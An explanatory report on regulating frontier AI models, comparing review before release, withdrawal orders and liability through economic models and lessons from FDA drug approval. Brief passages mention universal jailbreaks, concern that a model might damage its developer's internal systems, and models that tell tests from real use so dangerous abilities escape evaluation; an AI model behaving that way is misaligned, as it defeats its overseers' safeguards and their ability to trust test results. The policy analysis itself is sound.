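# Review before release, intervention during deployment and liability after harm in the regulation of frontier AI

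## Three points at which the state can act on an AI model

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from translating a letter to writing software. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make some of the best known. A model's skill at writing code also helps people who write malware, and its knowledge of biology could help someone who wants a weapon, so governments have begun to regulate these models. They can act at three points. Before the public can use a model, someone outside the company can examine it (review before release). While people are using it, the government can order or ask the company to change, restrict, suspend or withdraw it (intervention during deployment). After it has done harm, a court can make the company pay (liability).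 The American government intervened during deployment in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a model already on general release.

Lawyers more often divide the field into *ex ante* measures, which prevent harm, and *ex post* measures, which respond to it. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count licences and tests before deployment as preventive, and incident reports and duties to take content down as responsive. They note that liability is partly both, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The AI Now Institute instead defines ex post regulation by timing, as covering whatever happens once the regulated activity has begun. By that definition, a withdrawal order and an award of damages are both ex post, although only the order can come before anyone is hurt.

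The choice between them depends partly on the kind of harm. Curl and Rozenshtein favour prevention where harm is hard to reverse or happens too fast to remedy, but they warn that prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and that rules for a technology with so many uses can easily be too broad. Waiting lets a society learn from what goes wrong, but victims suffer the harm first and then have to seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive.

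### One model from training to update

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides a model's life into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a usable system, deployment, and monitoring with updates. GPT-5.6, a family of three OpenAI models named Sol, Terra and Luna, went through these stages in 2026.

In pre-training, a developer runs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model learns from text and images. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a public document of test results, the company used public internet data and material from partners, users and paid trainers, then rewarded the models for good reasoning. A government with the legal power can already act at this stage, for instance by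 requiring a report or a permit before a large training run. But there is no public product to withdraw yet, and a court will rarely have an injury to consider.

The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff use the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff often use versions with fewer safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks). Staff may also let the model read private code or start training runs. At this stage, a regulator gets none of the information that customers and journalists provide after a public launch.

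The fullest public account of this stage concerns another model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely, because it was concerned that the model might damage the company's own systems. Staff had access from 24 February. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to selected partners for defensive security work.

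It is unsettled how far the law covers developers' internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper found that two laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require quarterly summaries about internal use, while a 2025 federal bill could not be enforced until a system left the company. They read the European Union's AI Act as probably covering internal use, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the point as open. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight as limited and proposes that developers report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, and what safeguards and management controls apply. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would also let the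 government intervene at this stage by asking a court to halt internal deployment, or development itself, if other measures had failed.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview on 26 June 2026. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that, at the American government's request, it would begin with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number at around 20 companies. A limited preview puts the state in an unusual position, because the model is already in use but few people would notice if the company withdrew it. Harm to a partner or a third party could also lead to a lawsuit.

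The system card for the wider launch followed on 9 July. OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards across many different requests. It kept the search running after launch. Liability matters most at this stage because the model can harm the most people. Intervention is also simplest, because the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls or rents, so the company can change a filter or cut off access without needing access to customers' computers.

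On 6 August OpenAI put a new version of Sol into ChatGPT under the same name, but kept the July version in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions, reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm the new Sol kept to policy in 90.1 percent of its replies, against 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users and promised to keep watching. An examiner who had passed the July version would have had to decide whether the August version was still the same product.

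A developer can change a model's safeguards soon after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had altered one of its safeguards by 11 June, according to the change log in the model's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 also had the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners and without some of the safeguards. A reviewer therefore has to judge a model's weights together with its safeguards and permitted users.

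Users also change what a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that people kept finding new abilities in released models, sometimes just by asking for a step-by-step answer, and that new tools could extend a model's abilities without changing its weights. The paper concluded that regulation should apply during development, at deployment and afterwards.

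### Four things that go by the name of review

Twelve companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, setting out how they would manage risk as their models improved. Some rules go further and require a company to give reasons for releasing a model; *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites European guidance to that effect. The company still decides whether to release the model, and its plan may not determine that decision. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos Preview from general sale and stated that its published policy had not required it to.

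Pre-release access lets a government body or an outside tester use the model before the public does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber, biological and other dangers. Anthropic weighed their results and made the decision about release. An American executive order of June 2026 planned a voluntary scheme of this kind, with government access for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026).

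Making the test compulsory does not by itself give the government power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A government without a formal veto may still be able to restrict a release by asking the developer. OpenAI said it limited the preview of GPT-5.6 in response to a government request, and objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

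In an independent audit, an outside firm checks evidence that only the company would otherwise vouch for. It might confirm that the safety tests took place as described, or that staff followed the published plan. Kwon and Casper found that neither the California nor the New York law provides for independent verification, so regulators in those states receive the company's summary of its risks without the underlying test data. After an auditor reports its findings, the company decides how to respond, unless a separate rule requires a clean report before the model can be sold.

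Pre-market approval, also called licensing or approval regulation, moves the decision to the state. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines it as a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some versions even develop it, until a regulator explicitly agrees on the basis of experiments that demonstrate safety. American regulators approve new drugs and new types of aircraft this way. If the regulator does not respond, the product normally stays off the market, whereas under the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, it would be allowed through.

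### Damages, fines and prosecutions

Liability law has two main standards. Under negligence, a company must pay damages if its failure to take reasonable care harmed someone. For example, a supermarket that leaves a spill on the floor for an hour owes damages to a customer who slips on it and is hurt. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes no matter how careful it was. A demolition firm whose explosives crack a neighbour's wall must pay to repair it, even if the firm took every known precaution.

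For an AI developer, negligence and strict liability differ mostly in what the two sides would argue about at trial. In a negligence case, they would argue over whether the company had tested enough and whether its safeguards matched normal practice, so its safety plan and any audit would become evidence. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to show that the company was careless, but would still have to prove that the model caused the injury, which may be hard when a criminal used it along with other tools. A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages a court might award, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. A safe harbour legally protects a company from some liability if it meets a stated standard.

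Penalties punish rule-breaking and can apply even if nobody was hurt. A regulator can impose an administrative fine itself, often subject to appeal. For example, a food inspector can fine a restaurant for a fridge that is too warm even if no diner has fallen ill. For a criminal penalty, which can include prison, a prosecutor must prove an offence in court, usually including what the accused knew or intended. A factory manager who forges safety test results may face such a penalty. Fines and prosecutions also help enforce the other two layers, since a duty to submit a model for testing or an order to withdraw it has little effect if a company can ignore it without punishment.

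### The two errors a reviewer can make

In 1937 the American firm S. E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for throat infections, after testing it for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly poison. Doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths within about a month, a medical association's laboratory found the cause, and the Food and Drug Administration sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the remaining supply. More than 100 people died, as *Certified Safe* recounts. In this case, the error of releasing a harmful product left named victims, a known poison and a manufacturer to blame.

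A reviewer can also make the opposite error and hold back a safe model. Suppose a reviewer tests 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. The test flags eight of the dangerous models and nine of the 90 safe ones, so the reviewer stops 17 models and releases 83. Use may eventually reveal the two dangerous models that were released. But nobody uses the stopped models, so no experience builds up to distinguish the nine safe ones from the eight dangerous ones, and the people the safe ones would have helped do not know it. A stricter pass mark on the same test would release fewer dangerous models but stop more safe ones, so reducing both errors together requires a better test.

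OpenAI made this complaint about its own preview, arguing that restricted access kept good tools from developers and from the people who defend computer systems. The company had a commercial interest in wider access, but the concern has some substance. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and nobody can count the flaws that defenders left unfixed while they waited for access.

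With AI the first error may be less visible than it was in 1937, because someone who uses a model to break into a company does not normally reveal which model they used. The results of tests before release are also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report* describes models that increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed until after launch.

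### Why an open-weight release removes the middle layer

Most of the models described so far run on computers that the developer controls, and users access them by sending requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. This benefits researchers and smaller firms, who can study and adapt models they could never afford to train.

Once people have copies of a model, the developer cannot switch those copies off. An order to withdraw the model can stop the developer from distributing more copies and make law-abiding websites and cloud companies remove theirs, but copies on private machines keep working. Users can also run the model without any filter that OpenAI runs on its own servers, and *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, stresses the danger that further training can remove refusals built into the weights.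 The developer can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

The release of Meta's language model LLaMA in February 2023 shows how little time a government might have to act. Meta shared the weights only with researchers who applied, but Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. A leak or theft can therefore turn a closed model into an open one, and a theft can happen before the developer has released anything. Once the weights are public, the state can rely only on any review done beforehand and on liability afterwards. Liability also becomes harder to apply, because no developer keeps a record of what people ask a model that runs on their own machines.

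## Economic models that combine approval, withdrawal and liability

Since the 1980s, economists have asked how much a government should rely on safety rules that apply in advance and how much on damages paid after harm. Much of the later work starts from two papers by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) lists four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

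Liability works better than safety rules when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, because each company can choose the precautions that suit its product. It works badly when a company could not pay for the harm, or when victims cannot trace an injury to its source and so never sue. A safety rule avoids both problems because it applies before any harm occurs. Liability is often cheaper to run, since courts act only after an accident, whereas a reviewer has to examine every product. Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should be handled mainly through liability, but that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct rules.

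### A company that can pay only part of the harm

Suppose a company's product could cause 10 billion dollars of harm. The chance of this is 2 percent if the company takes no special care, and 0.5 percent if it spends 100 million dollars on care. The expected harm is then 200 million dollars without care (2 percent of 10 billion) and 50 million with it. Spending 100 million dollars on care therefore reduces expected harm by 150 million dollars, a net gain to society of 50 million.

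The company, however, compares the cost of care with the damages it expects to pay. Suppose it can pay at most 3 billion dollars, which makes it judgment-proof for the other 7 billion. Suppose also that courts hold it liable only half the time. The table shows the expected amounts in millions of dollars.

| | Without care | With care | Saved by care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to society, and damages if the company always pays in full | 200 | 50 | 150 |
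| Damages if it pays in full, half the time | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Damages if it always pays, up to 3 billion | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Damages if it pays up to 3 billion, half the time | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

In the last row, care costs the company 100 million dollars and saves it 22.5 million, so it skips care. With only one of the two weaknesses, care would save it 75 million or 45 million dollars, which is still less than care costs. The company would take care only if it expected an accident to cost it at least about 6.7 billion dollars on average, which is why some proposals add compulsory insurance or punitive damages.

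Suppose a reviewer keeps the product off the market until the company takes care, and the review costs 20 million dollars. Society spends 120 million, including the review, and avoids 150 million in expected harm, so it gains 30 million.

That gain depends on the reviewer knowing which products need the care. For a product that could cause only 4 billion dollars of harm, care would save 60 million dollars, but the care and the review would cost 120 million, a net loss of 60 million. A reviewer who could not tell the two kinds apart would produce a net gain only if more than two-thirds of the products were the dangerous kind.

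### When liability adds something to a safety rule

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) models this problem mathematically. The mathematics also appears in a 1983 working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. The socially optimal spending on care, *x*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *h* is the harm the company could do and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. A company that faces only liability instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of everything the company owns. In the example above, *q* · min(*h*, *y*) is half of 3 billion dollars, so the company behaves as if its product could do only 1.5 billion dollars of harm.

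A regulator who relies on rules alone sets one standard of care, suited to a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. If companies are also liable for harm, some of the more dangerous ones will exceed the standard to avoid paying damages. The regulator can then lower the standard, which saves safer companies some unnecessary spending. Shavell therefore called the joint use of rules and liability "generally socially advantageous".

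If *q* or *y* is low enough, however, no company does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing to the rule. This matters for frontier AI because the harms that most worry governments could exceed what any developer can pay. But in Shavell's model each company can cause only one size of harm, whereas one AI model can cause many kinds. Damages may therefore make a developer more careful about a leak of customers' data, which it can pay for, even if they do nothing to make it more careful about an epidemic, which it could never pay for.

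In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation: Substitutes or Complements?* (1990), Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson asked whether having one of these tools reduces the need for the other, which would make them substitutes, or whether each does more good alongside the other, which would make them complements. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) cites this paper and Shavell's for the finding that a mix improves welfare when companies can escape suit or when courts are unpredictable. In those conditions the tools are complements. A company that cannot predict what a court will accept as reasonable care may take too little care or, out of caution, too much, and a safety rule at least sets a minimum. The tools are still partly substitutes, since Shavell's regulator can require less when companies are also liable.

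### Learning before and after release

Companies in Shavell's basic model know how dangerous their products are. Henry and colleagues drop that assumption in their model, where a product is either good or bad for society and nobody knows which. The company and the regulator start with the same belief, say a 60 percent chance that the product is good, and both see all the evidence that follows.

Before release, the company runs tests at its own expense and, as results come in, can abandon the product, keep testing or release it. After release, use of the product supplies further evidence at no direct cost, but a bad product harms people in the meantime. A good policy therefore needs three thresholds: the level of confidence in the product below which the company abandons it before release, the level above which the company releases it, and the level below which it is withdrawn after release.

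Henry and colleagues first worked out what an ideal planner would do. The planner's threshold for withdrawal lies between the other two. For instance, the planner might release a product at 80 percent confidence and withdraw it only if confidence fell to 40 percent. At 60 percent, the planner would keep an existing product on sale but would test a new one further, because testing can still resolve the uncertainty before the public is exposed.

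An unregulated company would skip testing, release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. The best way to correct this depends on how much of a good product's value the company can charge for. A vaccine maker, for example, earns nothing from people who stay healthy because their neighbours took the vaccine.

Suppose a product earns its maker 10 million dollars a month. If the product is good, it is worth 40 million a month to society. If it is bad, it does 40 million a month of harm to others, which is a net loss to society of 30 million after the maker's earnings. A maker liable for the full harm gains 10 million a month from a good product and loses 30 million from a bad one. If it considered only the current month, it would keep the product on the market only if it were at least 75 percent sure that the product was good,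 while society would want the product to stay if that probability were at least 43 percent.

A court could lower the maker's threshold to 43 percent by setting damages at $17.5 million a month. But the maker would still receive only a quarter of the benefit while paying the whole cost of testing, so it would give up on promising products too soon and release others with too little evidence.

A company ordered to withdraw a product keeps what it earned before the order. Reaching the market is therefore worth more to it than under a level of liability that leads to withdrawal at the same point, so it will test for longer. If the regulator also controls approval, the company still decides when to give up on testing. A company that captures nearly all the value of a good product, and bears none of the harm from a bad one, will keep testing a poor product for too long in the hope of approval,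 while one that captures little of the value will stop too early.

The best combination therefore changes with the benefit that the company cannot charge for:

| Benefit the company cannot charge for | Best combination |
|---|---|
| None | Liability for the full harm is enough |
| Small | Approval and withdrawal at the planner's thresholds, with some liability |
| Large | Approval and withdrawal at more lenient thresholds, with no liability |

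The last row supports pre-emption, the legal doctrine that a regulator's approval protects a company from later lawsuits. The US Supreme Court accepted that protection for medical devices in 2008 and refused it for drugs in 2009. Henry and colleagues' result justifies pre-emption only where a good product brings large benefits that its maker cannot charge for. Nobody has a reliable measure of those benefits for frontier AI, so a government asked to grant a developer this protection would have to rely on an estimate.

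### Mandatory testing when damages have a ceiling

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models an AI developer that first chooses how novel its algorithm will be. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its effects on other people are less certain. The developer can release the algorithm to everyone immediately or first run a beta test with a small group to learn how much harm the algorithm does. After a beta test, the developer decides whether to sell the algorithm to the whole population.

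They found that requiring tests and approving only algorithms that passed would still not produce the best outcome. The regulator could stop a harmful algorithm, but the developer would choose too novel a design, because other people would bear most of the harm from anything that was approved. Unlimited liability would solve this by making the developer pay for all the harm. In practice, a developer has limited liability, which the paper models by capping damages at the developer's revenue.

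Suppose an AI system would bring in 100 million dollars, which is also its full value to users, and has a 30 percent chance of doing 400 million dollars of harm to others. The expected harm is 120 million dollars, more than the system's value, so the developer should not release it untested. But the developer can lose only its revenue, so it expects to pay 30 million in damages and keep 70 million, and it releases the system at once.

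If the government requires a test before release and the test reveals the harm, the developer has nothing to gain from release because damages would take all the revenue. If the test shows that the system is harmless, the developer releases it and keeps the full 100 million. Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that mandatory testing with limited liability comes close to the best outcome, and that the developer does not need the regulator's approval. Testing delays algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately, but they considered the loss from this delay small because testing usually takes up only a small part of an algorithm's life.

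The result depends on courts collecting the damages every time. If the developer in the example expected to escape liability half the time, it would expect to pay 50 million dollars and keep 50 million, so it would release the system even after a test had shown the harm, unless a regulator could stop it. Shavell's point about companies that escape suit therefore weakens the case for leaving the final decision to the developer.

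The three economists later changed their recommendation for a different reason. A 2025 revision and the May 2026 version allow for developers who are more optimistic than the rest of society. If the developer in the example believed the chance of harm was 1 percent, it would expect to pay only 4 million dollars even under unlimited liability, so it would release the system. A tax based on expected harm could correct for this, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. Developers would have a reason to feign pessimism, because that would reduce their tax.

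The 2026 version therefore proposes that the regulator first either allow full release or limit the algorithm to a test group, and then use the results to approve wider release or order withdrawal. Because the limit is a number of users, it works whatever the developer privately believes. It also works when the developer has limited liability.

The size of the test group depends on how much information each additional user provides. In the model, a test with *m* users reveals the harm with probability (*m*/*k*)<sup>*a*</sup>, where *k* is the number of users that would make this certain and *a* is less than 1. If *k* is 10,000 and *a* is 0.5, a test with 2,500 users has an even chance of revealing the harm. Early users add the most information, so some testing is always worthwhile. The regulator should choose a larger group if the information is worth more, and a smaller one if the test itself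 could do more harm.

The 2023 result could still be right despite the changed recommendation. The 2026 version starts with an algorithm the developer has already designed, so it leaves out the choice of how novel to make it, which made approval insufficient in the 2023 version. A government could reasonably use approval to decide what reaches the public and keep liability to influence what companies build.

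Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, as a real example of the limited testing they describe. The example fits only partly, because partners' defensive use of the model reveals little about what a hostile user would do with it.

### Who should look for the harm

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask who will look for harm when the search takes resources away from development. By contrast, Henry and colleagues assume that all test results are public, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a beta test costs nothing to set up. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, each dollar a company spends on investigating harm reduces the chance that its product will work. The regulator can act only after the product is on the market, when it can investigate within a fixed budget, fine the company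 for proven harm, or try to ban the product as a precaution without proof of harm.

In the efficient arrangement, either the regulator or the company does most of the investigating, depending on who can do it at lower cost. Figueroa and colleagues would have regulators do most of it in aerospace, where the methods for assessing harm are well established, and companies do most of it in digital platforms, where officials find harm hard to assess. But they found that the fines, budgets and powers that lead a regulator to make the best decisions give the company no reason to investigate.

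If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, finding harm only gets a company fined. If the regulator bans such products, the company's evidence could persuade it to lift the ban, but the fine would take all the profit. To get companies to investigate, a government has to accept some bad decisions by the regulator. For example, it could allow precautionary bans even where the expected harm is small, or keep fines low where the expected harm is large.

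This model does not include a duty to test before release. Such a duty would remove part of the problem, because a developer could no longer choose to remain ignorant. But the developer could still choose easy tests, so the regulator would need enough expertise to judge them.

### How well the assumptions fit frontier AI

The worked example assumes a 2 percent starting chance of harm, but nobody has a figure that firm for frontier AI. If care still removes three-quarters of the risk, care and review together lose 45 million dollars when the true starting chance is 1 percent and gain 180 million when it is 4 percent. Reasonable people's estimates of the starting chance could span a wider range than this.

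Tests help regulators less than the economic models suggest. Henry and colleagues assume that everyone knows how reliable the evidence is, but some AI models can distinguish tests from real use, and repeated good results from such a model should raise confidence only a little. Unknown odds can also make a regulator too cautious. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) studies a regulator who does not know the odds and will be judged by others once the outcome is clear. This regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming.

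These models are less suited to irreversible harm. In Henry and colleagues' main model, harm builds up for as long as a bad product stays on the market, so withdrawal prevents most of it. They acknowledge that after a single disaster, liability no longer gives the company a reason to withdraw the product, and the regulator has to force it to. In Guerreiro and colleagues' 2026 model, harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a small test is relatively safe. But one person who gets help with a biological weapon could do as much damage whether the AI has 1,000 testers or millions of users, so for that danger the choice of testers matters more than their number.

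If a release cannot be undone, the two decisions in that model become one. The regulator should allow the algorithm if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and otherwise forbid it. Open-weight models come close to this case, although a regulator could still require a period of use on the developer's own servers before the weights become public. Henry and colleagues' reasoning would also support lenient approval and no liability for developers of open-weight models, because they give away much of the value they create. But that leniency depends on the regulator being able to withdraw a product that turns out badly, so it should not extend to models that nobody can recall.

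In Shavell's model, the regulator sets one standard for all companies because it cannot tell them apart. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so a regulator with enough skilled staff could examine each company separately, and liability would lose some of its advantage. But a company with few competitors can charge for more of the value it creates, which strengthens the case for some liability in Henry and colleagues' model. They also warn that agencies struggle to build expertise in fast-moving industries and that companies can easily capture a specialised regulator.

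Competition also affects how much companies investigate. Figueroa and colleagues found that each company in a race for the market spends less on looking for harm than a monopolist would. Their combined spending can still be higher because several companies are looking, but only if luck plays a large part in who wins. If the better-funded company nearly always wins, the total falls and the regulator has to do more of the work.

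Frequent updates to AI models weaken the claim that mandatory testing costs little. OpenAI replaced the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT after four weeks, so if every version had to undergo a 30-day test, the test would have lasted longer than that version stayed in the product. A regulator could limit testing to large changes, but Henry's and Guerreiro's economic models do not cover that choice, because in both the product stays the same from the first test to withdrawal.

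Change after release also makes it harder to promise companies that an approval is final. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) studied activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clearer only once they are under way. They identified conditions in which a regulator should commit in advance not to reopen its decision. A hospital or bank that has built its systems around an AI model would value this commitment, since withdrawal would disrupt its work. But the regulator could not then reopen the approval if users found dangerous new abilities in the model.

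## Drug approval and the proposals to copy it for AI models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises a medicine from before its first human trial until it leaves the market, and can withdraw its approval if later evidence about the drug is unfavorable. Many proposals to license AI models start from this system.

Congress built the drug approval system in stages. A 1906 law let officials inspect drugs already on sale and remove them. After the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, a new law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug works and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

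### From animal tests to withdrawal

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then files an investigational new drug application describing the human trials it plans, and may begin them after 30 days unless the FDA orders it to wait. According to the FDA, Phase 1 trials typically involve 20 to 80 people, Phase 2 trials a few dozen to about 300, and Phase 3 trials several hundred to about 3,000. Phase 1 trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Later trials test the drug in patients to find out whether it works and what harm it does.

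If the results are good, the company submits a new drug application containing a proposed label and every study, including any that went badly. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. According to *Step 4*, an FDA guide for patients, reviewers have six to ten months for the review itself. Doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists each examine their own part of the evidence, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or missing data. A senior official then approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong. A company that gets this letter can run more studies, ask for a hearing or give up.

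The FDA calls a drug safe if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks for the proposed use. It can therefore approve a cancer drug with side effects it would not accept in a headache pill. For serious illnesses without a good treatment, it can also approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that probably predicts a benefit, such as a lower level of HIV in the blood. The company must then keep studying the drug, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the benefit does not appear.

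Trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 percent chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people will have it. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will have it. The FDA therefore collects reports of injuries after approval and can require further studies. It can also require a warning on the label, which keeps the drug available to patients who need it, or take the drug off the market.

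These later powers are weaker in practice. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. A maker has less reason to finish such studies quickly once its drug is earning money.

### When an approved product can still lead to a lawsuit

FDA approval protects companies from lawsuits over some products but not others. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. Riegel sued the manufacturer over the catheter's design and label. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review of medical devices, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. A 1976 law bars states from imposing requirements on devices that differ from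 or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that damages under state law would amount to such a requirement, because a jury would be demanding a safer catheter than the one the FDA had approved.

Despite this protection, patients can sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules. In 1996 the Court had also refused to protect the maker of a pacemaker wire that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled one already on sale. That type of check took about 20 hours on average.

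The Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after an injected anti-nausea drug entered an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. A jury awarded her 7.4 million dollars, and Wyeth, the drug's maker, argued that federal approval of the label should have blocked the claim. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had written no general bar on such suits for prescription drugs, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning before seeking approval. To block the claim, Wyeth would have needed clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. Two years later, the Court protected makers of generic drugs from similar claims because they must copy the brand-name label and cannot change it themselves.

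If Congress licensed AI models, it would have to choose between these rules. A developer that can tighten a filter within hours resembles Wyeth, and immunity from liability would remove one of its reasons to act on a danger it discovered after approval. Immunity would be easier to justify if the regulator had examined the disputed safeguard closely and the developer could not change it without permission, but a brief check before release would justify very little protection.

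### Evidence that companies would not otherwise produce

Drug companies know a lot about their products partly because they must study them before selling them. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which drew on a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, treats this as the main lesson of drug approval. Before the FDA existed, the drug industry was about as opaque as the AI industry is now. Approval put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, and the research it required built up expertise that regulators, doctors and rival companies could use.

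AI developers already do red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The AI Now Institute objects that the developer usually chooses the tests and the measure of success, and that red teaming doesn't test whether the product does what buyers expect. Before a drug trial, the drug company and the FDA agree on what result would count as success.

The institute also argues that the threat of refused approval is a stronger incentive than a fine, because a rich technology company can budget for fines, but a refusal stops sales. If a model earned 500 million dollars a month, a fine of 50 million dollars would cost the company three days' revenue, while a three-month delay would cost it 1.5 billion. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a company with a profitable drug needs the regulator's trust for the next one. AI developers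 are in a similar position, since new models soon overtake old ones.

The AI Now Institute's views on FDA-style review offer only limited support for licensing frontier models. The institute took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and it thought such review would work best on finished applications. A reviewer can test whether a system for reading X-rays finds tumours, but no single result would show that a general-purpose model works, because people will use it for thousands of different jobs. For general-purpose models, the institute wanted at least clear documentation, including of the training data, and it suggested that financial regulation might be a better guide to handling their wider risks.

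It also warned against copying the way the FDA pays for its work. According to *Certified Safe*, company fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion the agency budgeted for medical product safety in 2024. The fees pay for faster reviews, but they also give the industry influence over its regulator.

### Where an AI model differs from a drug

Every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators could do this with AI models. Businesses adapt models with further training or new tools, and if each altered version counts as a new product, the regulator will always have more versions to review. If they don't count as new products, one approval may cover products that nobody has tested. It is also unclear who should apply for approval. The business that adapts a model controls how people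 use it, but often only the original developer knows enough to test it properly.

Uncertainty about harm is a deeper problem. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will occur. With AI, regulators may be able to name a harm but not its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may also fail to imagine the harm. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, in which regulators did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They consider the difference in uncertainty between drugs and AI perhaps the greatest obstacle to copying the FDA, though they also warn regulators not to impose the strictest rule merely because someone can imagine a catastrophe.

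The objection applies less to dangers that experts can already describe. Testers can check whether a model helps someone make a known pathogen or break into a common type of server, even if nobody knows how many people would try. An approval system limited to a few such dangers would be easier to run than one that had to certify models as safe in general, but it would give no assurance about other dangers.

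A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, but a model can help one user harm people in many countries who have never used it. A national regulator cannot keep out the effects of a model built abroad, and strict rules at home might encourage developers to move. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international standards matter more for AI than for drugs. They also point out that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much danger, while someone could steal and use a model that had failed its safety tests. This is a reason to require approval before training as well as before release.

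Drug regulators also have outside help in monitoring companies. A company can hardly hide a trial that involves hospitals and thousands of patients, and doctors and insurers can refuse a drug they distrust. An AI developer, by contrast, can run a test on its own computers and tell nobody the result.

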